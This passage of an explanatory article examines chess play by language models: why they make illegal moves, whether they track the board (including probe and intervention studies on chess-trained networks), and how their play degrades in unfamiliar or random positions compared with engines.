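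o3 had a completely different problem. Only 1.6% of its answers in games were illegal moves, while more than half were unreadable. Six of its thirteen losses were forfeits, and with so few illegal moves, unreadable answers probably caused most of them. On the 1,000 fixed positions, 98% of its answers were legal without the list, so it could certainly write down a move. Liu and colleagues allowed reasoning models about 16,000 tokens per answer, and some of the unreadable answers may simply have run out of room, though they don't give a cause. They do say that models with this problem often got the format right on a later attempt.

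These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can do much better. In the Lichess-based rating list in the previous section, 99.7% of GPT-5.2's first answers were legal, even without a list of legal moves to choose from.

Language models sometimes choose illegal moves even when the prompt lists the legal ones. Given such a list, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro chose an illegal move in 5.9% of its answers, and Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, a small model for programming, did so in 43.5%. Choosing a move from a list takes no knowledge of chess, so these are failures to follow instructions.

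The same kind of failure is common in LLM Chess, where models have to ask for the list of legal moves. Kolasani and colleagues found that reasoning models lost 24% of their games against a random mover through such errors, compared with 72% for non-reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 lost 60% this way. A model can forfeit without proposing an illegal move, because it also loses if it spends ten turns on a single move, for instance by repeatedly requesting the board.

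Some models play better without a list of legal moves. In the previous section, o4-mini scored higher against the random mover when it couldn't ask for the legal moves. GPT-4.1 solved 15.9% of ChessArena's puzzles without the list and 7.2% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19.9% without it and 14.0% with it. Liu and colleagues noticed that models with a list often skipped the analysis and picked a move immediately. The list can still help weaker models overall, and Qwen3-8B-Chess solved 3.4% without it and 10.5% with it.

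### Does an illegal move prove that the model lost the board?

One argument is that a language model that makes an illegal move must have the wrong position in mind. A player who knows the rules and where the pieces are won't choose a forbidden move, and language models know the rules, or can at least recite them. *ChessBench* explicitly draws this conclusion, saying that the model has "lost track of what the board actually looks like" when it makes such a move.

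Answers counted as illegal moves are often not choices of move at all. Of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's 70 illegal answers against Stockfish, 64 were game results, comments or unfinished promotions. An unfinished promotion may even be evidence that the model tracked the board correctly, because it had found a pawn ready to promote and a piece for it to capture.

Truncated answers don't support the conclusion either. Claude Opus 4.6 hit an output limit in 201 answers, which might have ended in legal moves if the limit had been higher. Hitting the limit suggests that the model had difficulty working through the position, which is a different problem from representing the position incorrectly.

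A model can list a piece's legal moves accurately and still choose illegal moves in a game, even when it is given the position. In a test separate from game play, Liu and colleagues gave models a FEN and a square, and asked which piece stood there and what its legal moves were. Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking identified every piece, and 99.9% of the moves it listed were legal. When it had to choose a move in a game, again with a FEN, 8.7% of its answers were illegal. Gemini 2.5 Pro also identified every piece, and 98.5% of the moves it listed were legal, but 9.2% of its answers in games were illegal.

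So these models could read the board and apply the rules when asked about one piece. It is harder to say why they made illegal moves in games. A model choosing a move writes out possible continuations, and it may end up giving a move that is legal only in a position three moves into that analysis. In a sense it has then lost track of the current position, even though the correct position is still in the prompt. Or it may have skipped the legality check that it does well when asked. The answers alone don't show which of these happened.

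Some weaker models failed earlier. DeepSeek-V3 identified the right piece from the FEN 97% of the time, but 18% of the moves it listed were illegal and it missed a quarter of the legal ones. It seems to have had trouble working out the moves.

The ChessBench summary's main evidence that the model loses track of the board is that a list of legal moves raised Claude Opus's share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. But besides replacing the board, the list applies the rules and gives every move in the notation that the harness accepts. It would have helped just as much if the model had known the position perfectly but written its moves in the wrong format. Losing track of the board also can't explain why 27% of the model's answers still weren't legal with the list in the prompt. The summary acknowledges that the result might come from trouble deriving legal moves instead.

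Withholding the board is a better test. In ChessArena's blindfold mode, a model gets only the moves and has to work out the position. These were the shares of legal answers on the same 1,000 positions when models had no list of legal moves.

| Model | With a FEN | Blindfold |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% |
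| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% |

The three reasoning models made more illegal moves without the FEN (the text record of the board position) in the prompt, probably because they lost track of the board, since nothing else about the positions had changed. GPT-4.1 and Claude did no worse without the FEN, so its absence did not cause their illegal moves.

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 often just moved the same piece again, so its result doesn't mean that it kept track of the game. In one long game, its last move had put a bishop on h3, and it answered `h3e6` with no sign of having worked out the position. This shortcut often gives a legal move, particularly with pieces that can reach many squares.

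A legal move is weak evidence that a model is tracking the board correctly. Liu and colleagues asked two models to write out the position as a FEN in blindfold mode. Doubao got it exactly right in 1 of 100 positions and DeepSeek-R1 in 5, although both found legal moves more than 40% of the time. Only an exact match counted, and many answers had the wrong move number, which would make an otherwise correct FEN fail. Even so, the models made legal moves in positions they couldn't reproduce.

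Models also misdescribe boards they have been given. *A Harness for LLM Chess*, a hobbyist's post on Lichess, argues that many illegal moves come from making models rebuild the position from a transcript. Its author wrote a program that always supplies the current position and rejects illegal moves. The models still made claims about the game so inaccurate that the author checked the logs to see whether they had received the board. The post has no measurements, but it fits the ChessArena results, in which most models given a FEN still made many illegal moves.

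An illegal move is a reason to suspect that a model has lost track of the position. The suspicion is stronger if the answer can be read as a move, the model works from a list of the moves played, and the illegal move would be sensible in a slightly different position. Finding out whether the network still represented the right position when it made the move requires examining its internal activity as well as its moves.

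### Why engines make no illegal moves

Engines never make illegal moves, and their training data can't be the reason. Only two players in ChessArena gave a legal move at every attempt: Maia-1100, whose network learned from human games, and the random mover, which had no training. Lc0, which learned from self-play, also has a clean record, as mentioned earlier.

All three use a move generator, which is stricter than the list of legal moves in a language model's prompt because the model can ignore the list. One could apply the same filter to a language model by ruling out every continuation that doesn't spell a legal move. The model would then never play an illegal move either, but it wouldn't have learned anything new about chess.

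Comparing what the two kinds of network have learned about the rules would require removing the engine's legal-move filter and counting how often the raw network's top-ranked move is illegal.

A filter would not fix the underlying weakness either. Qwen3-8B, the model that Liu and colleagues started from before its chess training, gave a legal move in only 9.8% of the 1,000 fixed positions. With a list of legal moves, this rose to 96.2%, but the model picked one of Stockfish's top three moves only 13.4% of the time, compared with 14.8% for the random mover.

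## Whether the model keeps track of the board

As the blindfold tests showed, a model can make legal moves in positions that it can't write out. When people say that a language model "tracks the board", they may mean any of these claims:

- The model can write down the position when somebody asks for it.
- The network's internal activity contains the position, whether or not the model can write it down.
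- The model uses that internal position to choose its moves.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Writing down the position

Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, gave 15 language models 3,500 chess questions in five categories.

| Category | Questions | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1,100 | List a piece's legal moves, or write the FEN after a few moves |
| Motifs | 600 | Find the pins, forks or discovered checks |
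| Short Tactics | 900 | Find the first move of a puzzle |
| Position Judgment | 500 | Pick the engine's evaluation from five options |
| Semantic | 400 | Pick the one comment in four that fits the last move |

GPT-5 with reasoning came first with 79.3% overall. It scored 97% on the structural questions but only 40% on position judgment, where guessing gives 20%. Without reasoning, its overall score was 44.0%. Across the models that Wen and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, reasoning added 14.7 percentage points on average.

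Three of the structural tasks test state tracking directly. The model gets a FEN from a real game and up to 15 half-moves (moves by one side) in UCI notation, and has to write the resulting FEN exactly. GPT-5 scored 97% on the 1,100 structural questions, so it got between 30 and 40 wrong. Even if all of those errors were among the 300 tracking questions, it got at least 87% of the tracking questions right. So GPT-5 can usually state the position after a few moves.

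Following a whole game is harder. With UCI notation, a model can carry out `g1f3` by moving whatever stands on g1 to f3. Standard algebraic notation (SAN) gives the same move as `Nf3`, so the model has to work out which knight can reach f3, and one mistake about the knights can lead to another. Aidan Cooper's PGN2FEN (2025) uses this harder notation, giving the model a game record in SAN and requiring the exact FEN. Wen and colleagues say it exposes failures to reconstruct the position over long sequences. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) also test for the exact board after a series of moves, with a benchmark built from 1,010 million real games.

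Tracking errors add up over a game, as illegal moves do. A model that applies 99% of half-moves correctly and never recovers from a mistake has an 86% chance of holding the correct position after 15 half-moves, the longest sequence in ChessQA, but only a 45% chance after 80, the length of a forty-move game.

GPT-5 sometimes also got positions wrong when the prompt contained the FEN. Wen and colleagues found answers in which it misplaced a knight or invented a piece. To measure how much such errors lowered scores, they gave two weaker models a plain list of the pieces and their squares. Claude 3.5 Haiku's overall score rose from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. Up to 2.9 points of the gain may be artificial, because one of the 50 tasks is to write that same list. The list removed only about a tenth of each model's errors, so most of them probably had causes other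 than misreading the FEN.

### How one missed capture spoils a game

In this short game, White captures en passant on the third move:

`1. e4 e6 2. e5 d5 3. exd6 cxd6 4. Nf3 Nf6 5. Be2 Be7 6. O-O O-O 7. c4 Nc6`

In an ordinary capture, the capturing piece replaces the captured one on the same square. Here the white pawn lands on d6 while the black pawn disappears from d5, a square that the notation `exd6` doesn't mention. Suppose a model moves the white pawn correctly but leaves the black pawn on d5, and then makes no further mistake. These are the real final position and the model's version of it:

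`r1bq1rk1/pp2bppp/2nppn2/8/2P5/5N2/PP1PBPPP/RNBQ1RK1 w - - 1 8`

`r1bq1rk1/pp2bppp/2nppn2/3p4/2P5/5N2/PP1PBPPP/RNBQ1RK1 w - - 1 8`

The only difference is in the fourth row, where `8` (eight empty squares) has become `3p4`. The model handled the nine later half-moves correctly, but this error makes all ten positions from White's third move onwards wrong. Over the whole game, the model got 98.9% of the squares right but only four of the 14 positions.

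The error would also be hard to notice from the model's play. If the model has White, the legal moves at moves 4 to 7 are the same on both boards. An illegal move, the capture `cxd5`, first appears legal on the wrong board at move 8. If the model has Black, it may overlook the natural pawn advance from d6 to d5, because the pawn that should be gone blocks it. It would then play some other legal move, perhaps a weaker one, and the error would not show up in a count of illegal moves.

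How long such an error lasts depends on how the model works. If it writes an updated position after every move, it copies the mistake forward until another piece lands on d5. If it answers straight from the move list, it could get d5 wrong on one move and right on the next. But it then has little computation available for replaying the game, because a network passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces a token. A commenter on *sydney can play chess and kind of keep track of the board*, a post about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, argued that the chatbot got fewer rounds of computation than the game had moves. The commenter suggested describing the moves in ordinary language, which takes more tokens and so gives the model more computation. Reasoning text does the same, which may be part of why it helped so much in ChessQA.

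### What a probe finds in a chess-trained model

Researchers study what a network represents internally with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact, such as which piece is on a square, from the network's activity. Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on chess in 2021 and found that it could play legal moves, but they did not examine its internal representations. Karvonen (2024) examined those of two small transformers, with 25 and 50 million parameters, in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*.

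Karvonen trained two models on 16 million human games from Lichess to predict the next character of PGN text. They were given neither the rules nor any ordinary English, so they are chess models, not general language models. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's lowest level, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo. In a random sample of 100 games, every game differed from every game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't just reproducing games from its training data.

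For each square *i* and each layer *l* of the network, Karvonen trained a separate probe:

$$P_{i,l} = \text{Softmax}(A_l \cdot W_{i,l})$$

Here *A* is the network's activity after that layer, a list of 512 numbers, and *W* is a table of weights that the probe learns. The output *P* gives a probability for each of 13 possibilities: an empty square or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. The probe only computes weighted sums, so it has little capacity to work out the position from the moves. If it identifies the pieces correctly, the network must already have computed most of the position.

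Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games that the models had not seen, and tested them on another 10,000. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger model and 99.1% in the smaller one. Probes trained on networks of the same design with random parameters reached about 75%, presumably because many squares are empty or still hold their original piece. Accuracy peaked at layer 12 of 16 in the larger model and layer 6 of 8 in the smaller one, so the position is available before the final layers produce a move.

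In the larger model, the probe did worst on the opponent's king, with an F1 score (a measure that combines misses and false alarms) of 0.983, compared with 0.997 for empty squares. Since every position has exactly one such king, the probe must have misplaced it in roughly one position in 60. Some of these errors may come from the probe rather than the network.

Probing large general models is harder, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't give outsiders access to the internal activity of their main models. Outsiders can probe some models with public parameters. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, to predict moves in Othello. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples. So larger language models can also learn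 to encode a board when they train on one game. But the study doesn't show how well a model encodes a chess position when chess was only one part of its training text.

### Whether the model uses the position it encodes

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might still choose its moves in some other way. Karvonen tested this by removing a piece from the network's internal board. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2, and changed the network's activity *x* to

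$$x' = x + \alpha p_d$$

where *p* is the direction in which the probe detects "my pawn on c2" and α sets the strength of the change. A negative α removes the pawn. The move list in the prompt stayed the same. The model then produced five moves, and Karvonen checked whether they were legal on the real board and on a board without the deleted piece.

| Larger model | Legal on the real board | Legal without the deleted piece |
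|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Piece removed from internal activity | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The unchanged model did badly on the reduced board mainly because it kept moving the deleted piece. After the change, 92% of its moves were legal on the reduced board, although the prompt still described the original game. This is strong evidence that the network determines which moves are possible using the board that the probe reads. The change was rather crude, since deleting the c2 pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the internal board. When the strength of the change was tuned separately for each position, about 98% of the moves were legal, but that figure is an upper bound because the tuning looked for a strength that worked.

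Karvonen's games after random openings are better evidence than this experiment of whether the moves were good. The larger model's score against Stockfish's lowest level fell from 69.6% to 16.7% when games started from positions reached by 20 random moves. Random moves sometimes leave one side losing, but this should happen to both sides about equally often, so it probably explains little of the drop. The model may have lost track of the board.

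Part of the explanation is that the networks also estimate how strong the players are, as Karvonen had found. This estimate helps a model predict human moves, because weak players are more likely to make weak moves. A probe on the larger model could separate players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a network with random parameters. The probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as the play of weak players.

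Karvonen then took the average difference in the network's activity between games by strong and weak players and added it to the network. The score rose from 16.7% to 43.2% after random openings, but only from 69.6% to 72.3% from the normal starting position. This recovered half of the points lost after random openings, without giving the model any new information about where the pieces stood. The model had apparently played badly partly because it was predicting the moves of weak players.

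The model can therefore track the position correctly and still choose a poor move. For example, *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* informally tested general models, with one game against each major model. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 completed a game without hallucinating, and both lost.

### Different routes to the same position

The move lists `1. e4 Nc6 2. Nf3 e5 3. Bb5` and `1. Nf3 Nc6 2. e4 e5 3. Bb5` reach the same position, the Ruy López. A player who looks only at the board will find the same legal moves after either one, but a model that relies on familiar sequences of moves might give different answers. A probe could miss this difference if it recovers the right pieces in both cases.

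Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, developed a test for this. It applies to any system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street map. In their definition, a model *m* recovers the system *W* if, for every state *q* and every sequence *s* that leads to it,

$$L^W(q) = L^m(s)$$

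The left side is the set of continuations that the rules allow from that state, and the right side is the set that the model accepts after that sequence. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, which is 1% in their main experiment.

Checking only whether the next move is legal can be very misleading. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 squares high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states without keeping track of the board.

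Chess has less extreme cases of the same problem. After `1. Nf3 Nf6` and after `1. Nf3 Nf6 2. Rg1 Rg8 3. Rh1 Rh8`, the pieces are on the same squares and White has the same legal moves. But in the second game, both sides have lost the right to castle kingside because their rooks have moved. This changes White's options only after moves such as `g3 g6 Bg2 Bg7`, when White can castle in the first game but not in the second. Testing whether a model has kept track of the rook moves therefore requires a continuation five half-moves long.

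The test therefore uses longer continuations to measure compression and distinction. For compression, it takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. For distinction, it takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal in only one of them. Vafa and colleagues first tried this on transformers trained to predict the next turn in routes through Manhattan. A perfect score in the last two columns is 1.

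| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the current location | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with varied traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The probe almost always found the right location in the model trained on random walks, but in half the cases, even this model accepted different continuations depending on the route taken to a location. The errors made the models trained on shortest paths worse at handling detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns with random detours, the share of valid routes from the model trained on plain shortest paths fell from 99% to 69%. The model trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half the turns were detours.

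Vafa and colleagues then tested two Othello models from earlier work by Li and colleagues, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games. The two models did about equally well on the older tests, which checked for legal moves and used probes. On the new test, the model trained on random games did well on both measures, while the championship model failed to group most pairs of openings that led to the same board. When detours were introduced, the model trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games, but the championship model failed immediately.

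The apparent advantage of random games over human ones in teaching a model about the board may largely reflect the amount of data. Karvonen points out that Li and colleagues' Othello data included only 132,921 human games, compared with 16 million synthetic ones. In the Manhattan experiment, the random walks were also the largest training set, with 91 million sequences. But quantity can't be the whole explanation there, because the routes with varied traffic outnumbered the plain shortest paths by more than ten to one, and the model trained on them did no better on compression. The variety of the routes probably mattered as well.

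The compression test also has a weakness when the model imitates people. Two openings can lead to the same board but attract different kinds of players, so a good predictor of human moves should give somewhat different probabilities after each. If a legal move gets 1.2% after one opening and 0.8% after the other, the test counts a difference even though the model has made no mistake about the board. This objection doesn't explain the failure under detours, which is better evidence that the championship model tracked the position poorly.

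Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models, using logic puzzles about seating arrangements rather than board games. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed all the seats. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and its compression score was 0.21. So a general model, too, can give correct answers while treating equivalent states differently.

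### How an accurate probe and frequent errors can both occur

A probe that is right on 99.6% of squares averages 0.26 errors per 64-square board. If the errors were independent, it would get the whole position right in 77% of cases, and the smaller model's probe, which is right on 99.1% of squares, would do so in 56%. Real errors tend to occur together, so the share of perfect boards is probably higher. Still, this partly explains why a test such as PGN2FEN, which gives no credit for a nearly correct FEN, can show frequent failures where a probe shows almost none.

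The positions differ too. Karvonen measured probe accuracy on ordinary Lichess games, the kind the networks trained on. The Manhattan results suggest that this accuracy may not carry over to unusual sequences.

A general model might represent the pieces well while continuing a game record and still make a mistake when writing the position as a FEN. During long reasoning, it may also confuse the real position with one from its own analysis.

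Finally, Karvonen's networks used all their capacity for chess, while a general model's capacity is shared among all the subjects in its training text, so its internal board may be less accurate. To separate these explanations, a researcher could probe a general model when it writes a wrong FEN or an illegal move. If the probe found the right position, the researcher would look for the fault in how the model wrote its answer or chose its move. If the probe found a wrong square, the researcher could correct it in the network's activity, the reverse of what Karvonen did, to test whether the error had caused the bad move.

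## Play in unfamiliar positions

Karvonen's chess network, trained only on game records, played much worse when its games began with random moves. Pleiss and colleagues tested general language models for the same weakness on three kinds of positions, with 500 of each.

The book positions come from the first moves of common openings. Each occurs in at least 1,000 games of the Lichess masters database, which holds more than 2.7 million games between strong players since 1952. For the random-move positions, a program played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded the result if it was in the database. These positions still look a bit like openings because most of the pieces remain on the board. For the random boards, the program put ten pieces per side on random squares, as long as the position was valid.

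The number ten comes from a small experiment in which Pleiss and colleagues simulated 50 games and looked up every position in the database. Both sides chose among Stockfish's three best moves. The share of positions found in the database fell quickly after the opening, and the missing positions had about 20 pieces on average.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so researchers can only estimate how familiar a position is to a model. Pleiss and colleagues argue that mistakes in classifying positions would make the gap between familiar and unfamiliar ones look too small, because a random board that was in the training text would be easier for the model. That seems right, and any particular random board is very unlikely to have been there anyway.

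A random mover and Lc0, with two seconds per move, provided the baselines.

### Splitting the average loss

Because an illegal or unreadable answer counts as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, an average loss combines how often a model fails to give a legal move with how bad its legal moves are. If *s* is the share of illegal answers and *m* the average loss on legal moves, the overall average is

$$L = 1000\,s + (1 - s)\,m$$

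Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an average loss of 14.0 on the book positions, where 0.2% of its answers were illegal. Penalties for illegal answers account for 2 of the 14 points, which leaves about 12 centipawns per legal move. On the random boards, its average loss was 728.6 and 51.6% of its answers were illegal. Penalties account for 516 points, or about 70%, of that average. Dividing the remaining 212.6 by the legal share of 0.484 gives 439 centipawns per legal move, so the model's legal moves were also much worse on the random boards.

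| Player | Illegal: book | Illegal: random moves | Illegal: random boards | Loss per legal move: book | Loss: random moves | Loss: random boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 54 | 394 | 749 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 36 | 325 | 535 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 26 | 292 | 537 |
| GPT-5, moderate effort | 0% | 0% | 12.4% | 9 | 70 | 186 |
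| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 12 | 136 | 439 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 13 | 318 | 392 |
| Lc0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4 | 18 | 54 |

The GPT rows use moves written in UCI notation, for which Pleiss and colleagues report all the figures. The Gemini and Claude rows use SAN, the notation of the main analysis, and their losses per legal move are calculated from the formula. On the random-move positions, about 29% of GPT-5's answers at minimal effort were illegal in SAN, compared with 21% in UCI, so some of the illegal moves were probably notation mistakes.

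*Trapped in the Past?*, an earlier version of the paper by Pleiss and colleagues, has the Gemini and Claude figures the other way round. The later assignment fits the count of Claude's cut-off answers. On the random boards, 360 of Claude's 500 answers counted as illegal, including 200 that were cut off at the output limit. Of the other 300, 54.3% were illegal, which is close to Gemini's rate. Leaving out the cut-off answers may understate Claude's illegal rate, since it probably hit the limit on the harder boards. With a higher limit, the rate could have been anywhere from about 33%, if all the cut-off answers had ended in legal moves, to about 72%, if none had.

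Claude also lost less than Gemini per legal move on the random boards, although its overall average loss was higher (829.7 against 728.6). Neither comparison is very reliable, because the two models gave legal moves in different positions.

The random mover never incurs the penalty for illegal moves. This is a large part of why it beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on all three kinds of position, and GPT-5 at minimal effort on all but the book positions. When Pleiss and colleagues left illegal moves out, GPT-5 at minimal effort lost about a quarter as much as random legal play on the book positions. On the random boards, none of the three models did better than random legal play. The random-board result is the basis for their claim that performance collapses to random levels in unfamiliar positions.

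### Illegal moves and check

The side to move is in check on 54% of the random boards, compared with 3.4% of the random-move positions and 0.4% of the book positions. A player in check often has just a few legal moves, so a move that doesn't take the check into account will nearly always be illegal.

GPT-5 at moderate effort gave illegal answers on 21.9% of the random boards where its king was in check (about 59 of 270), compared with 0.9% of the others (two of 230). When its king was not in check, it almost always gave legal answers, even on boards that no human game would produce.

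Check explains a smaller share of the weaker models' illegal answers. On the random boards, it was involved in 97% of illegal answers from GPT-5 at moderate reasoning effort, but 57% of those from GPT-3.5. Even among positions without a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in positions reached by random moves to 51.7% on random boards.

GPT-5's errors can't be due to check alone either. The side to move was also in check in 17 of the random-move positions, and at moderate effort GPT-5 gave a legal answer in all of them. If it had failed at the 21.9% rate of the random boards, the chance of no failures would have been about 1.5%. This may be because checks are easier to miss on a random board, where a bishop or queen can attack the king from almost anywhere, than in an opening, where most checks come from a few familiar squares.

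Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their most robust evidence, because the rules are the same in every position and applying them takes no strategic judgement. But the book positions hardly test the rule about check. A model that ignores checks will still give a legal move nearly every time in the opening, but on a random board it will give an illegal one about half the time. Some of the increase in illegal moves may therefore come from an existing gap in the models' rule-following that familiar positions don't reveal.

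### What more reasoning changes

At minimal effort, GPT-5 was hardly better than GPT-4o on the random boards. Pleiss and colleagues take this as a sign that progress slows outside the training data. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the average loss fell by 35% on the random-move positions and 9% on the random boards. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, it fell by 11% and 6%. On the book positions, each step reduced the loss by about 70%.

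The comparison uses GPT-5 at a setting where it barely reasons. Raising its reasoning effort to moderate reduced the loss by 85% on the random-move positions and 65% on the random boards, far more than either change of model did. So the slowdown applies to models that answer almost immediately, and is only weak evidence about models that reason first.

Pleiss and colleagues also calculate that reasoning improved GPT-5's play by 22.6% per 1,000 tokens on the book positions but only 3.8% on the random boards. They conclude that reasoning mostly amplifies what the model has memorized. Their measure divides the percentage improvement by the number of tokens, and GPT-5 wrote about 17,000 tokens per random board, compared with 3,400 per book position. Since no improvement can exceed 100%, even perfect play on the random boards would have scored only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens.

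The result is the opposite when measured in centipawns. According to the UCI figures, 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced centipawn loss by about 13 on the book positions, 31 on the random-move positions and 33 on the random boards. There was more loss to reduce on the unfamiliar boards, but the figures don't support the idea that reasoning only helps a model to remember.

Even if the models that barely reasoned played at random level, GPT-5 at moderate effort seems to have played better than that. Random legal moves lose roughly 535 centipawns on a random board, while GPT-5 lost 186. Its loss was still about 20 times what it lost on the book positions.

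The study doesn't include GPT-5 at high effort, so it doesn't show how much further reasoning would reduce the errors. The best score on Epoch AI's puzzles, which come from games that begin with random moves, is 79%. This suggests that newer models with large token budgets handle a milder kind of unfamiliarity fairly well.

### How much worse Lc0 gets

Lc0, which learned without human games, also played worse on the unfamiliar boards. Its average loss was 25.10 centipawns over all 1,500 positions and ranged from 3.91 to 53.73 across the three kinds of position, which puts the middle average at about 17.66. Pleiss and colleagues don't say in their text which average belongs to which kind, but the spread of the losses makes it fairly clear. The standard deviation for the lowest average is 5.1, so nearly every move was close to Stockfish's choice, as expected in well-known openings. For the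 highest average it is about 180, which fits boards where a careless move can lose a queen.

On this reading, Lc0's loss grew about 14-fold from the book positions to the random boards. In the main analysis, GPT-5's grew about 16-fold at minimal effort and 25-fold at moderate effort. These ratios are misleading. They are not good evidence that a self-play engine copes with unfamiliar boards only slightly better than a language model, or for Pleiss and colleagues' claim that reasoning widens the relative gap.

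Proportional growth in average loss is a poor measure of robustness for a player that is already terrible in familiar positions, because the scoring caps every loss at 1,000. GPT-3.5's average loss grew only 1.5-fold in unfamiliar positions, from 648 to 989, which would make it by far the most robust of the three players by this measure.

A few illegal moves also affect the ratio for GPT-5. At minimal effort, 3% of its answers on the book positions were illegal, and the penalties for them make up more than half of its average loss of 56 on those positions. This makes the increase from that baseline look smaller. On legal moves alone, GPT-5's loss grew about 20-fold at both effort levels, so more reasoning did not widen the relative gap in legal-move quality.

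Lc0 lost about 50 more centipawns per move on the random boards than on the book positions, while GPT-5 at moderate effort lost about 177 more per legal move. Lc0 even lost less on the random boards than GPT-5 did on the random-move positions (54 centipawns against 70).

Lc0's average also does not show how unevenly its losses were distributed. A player that lost about 650 centipawns in one position in twelve, and nothing in the others, would have the same mean and standard deviation. Some of the large losses may have come in positions that were already won, where they matter little. Others may have been real blunders, perhaps because Lc0 had only two seconds per move. One would have to check whether the positions with large losses have something in common to find out whether they reflect a blind spot.

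### Unfamiliar or just difficult?

The three kinds of position differ in much more than familiarity. In the book positions, each side has nearly all its pieces, worth about 39 points in total (a pawn is 1 and a queen 9). On the random boards, each side averages about 25 points, with large variations. If the program drew the two sides independently, one side would typically be ahead by about five points, the value of a rook. The number of legal moves also varies far more on the random boards.

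Pleiss and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from these other differences. They argue that nobody could with commercial models, because any position far from human games has to be structurally odd. This is too pessimistic, because mirroring a position, for example, can make it less familiar without making it harder.

One defence of this argument is that the random-move positions look fairly normal and still caused many errors. But random moves leave pieces undefended, which gives every player more chances to make mistakes. Lc0's loss was about 4.5 times as high on these positions as on the book positions. GPT-5 at moderate effort gave no illegal answers on the random-move positions, so at that effort setting the argument concerns only the quality of its moves.

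The study also has no human players for comparison. Human experts rely heavily on recognizing familiar groups of pieces, and Pleiss and colleagues accept that people might also choose weaker moves on random boards. But they expect people to keep following the rules, and they cite a 2023 experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which experts and novices had to detect double checks on boards that showed the pieces either as the usual symbols or as letters. The letters slowed the players down, but both groups made errors in fewer than 1% of cases.

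That experiment changed how the pieces looked and used a simplified task, so it is weak evidence about full boards with twenty scattered pieces. Most club players would probably notice a check on such a board if they could see it. But the models got the position as a line of text (FEN), in which one has to count squares to tell whether a bishop and a king are on the same diagonal. A fair test would give people the same text and no time limit.

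The text format may also cause errors that have little to do with chess. Language models read common strings as a few large tokens and unusual ones as many small tokens, so a random board may be harder to read than a famous opening. Pleiss and colleagues treat this as one more way of depending on memorized patterns. Still, it matters whether a model misread the board or read it correctly and chose a bad move, and the plain list of pieces that Wen and colleagues gave their models would be a simple way to check.

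### Changing the setup or the rules

An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of familiarity. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed one assumption in each of eleven tasks that language models did well. For example, the models had to add in base 9 instead of base 10. The reasoning stays the same, so if the changed task is about as hard as the original, a drop in performance suggests that the model relied on familiarity with the usual version.

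Wu and colleagues asked models whether each of 400 four-move openings was legal. In the changed version, the knights and bishops had swapped places in the starting position. This makes the ordinary first move `Nf3` illegal and `Ng3` legal, because the nearest knight starts on f1. They also asked where the knights and bishops stood, to check that the models had understood the change.

GPT-4 did substantially worse on the changed tasks than on the originals. But the four models still did better than chance on most of the eleven tasks, so they had some general ability as well as habits tied to the usual version. For chess, this is clearer evidence about the effect of familiarity than the random boards, because checking an opening takes about the same work in both versions. However, the chess task tests only the rules, and the models date from 2023.

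Newer reasoning models have trouble when the rules change. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on atomic chess, a variant in which every capture also blows up the pieces around it. If a white knight takes the pawn on f7 early in the game, the explosion destroys the black king and White wins. In ordinary chess, the same capture usually loses a knight for a pawn.

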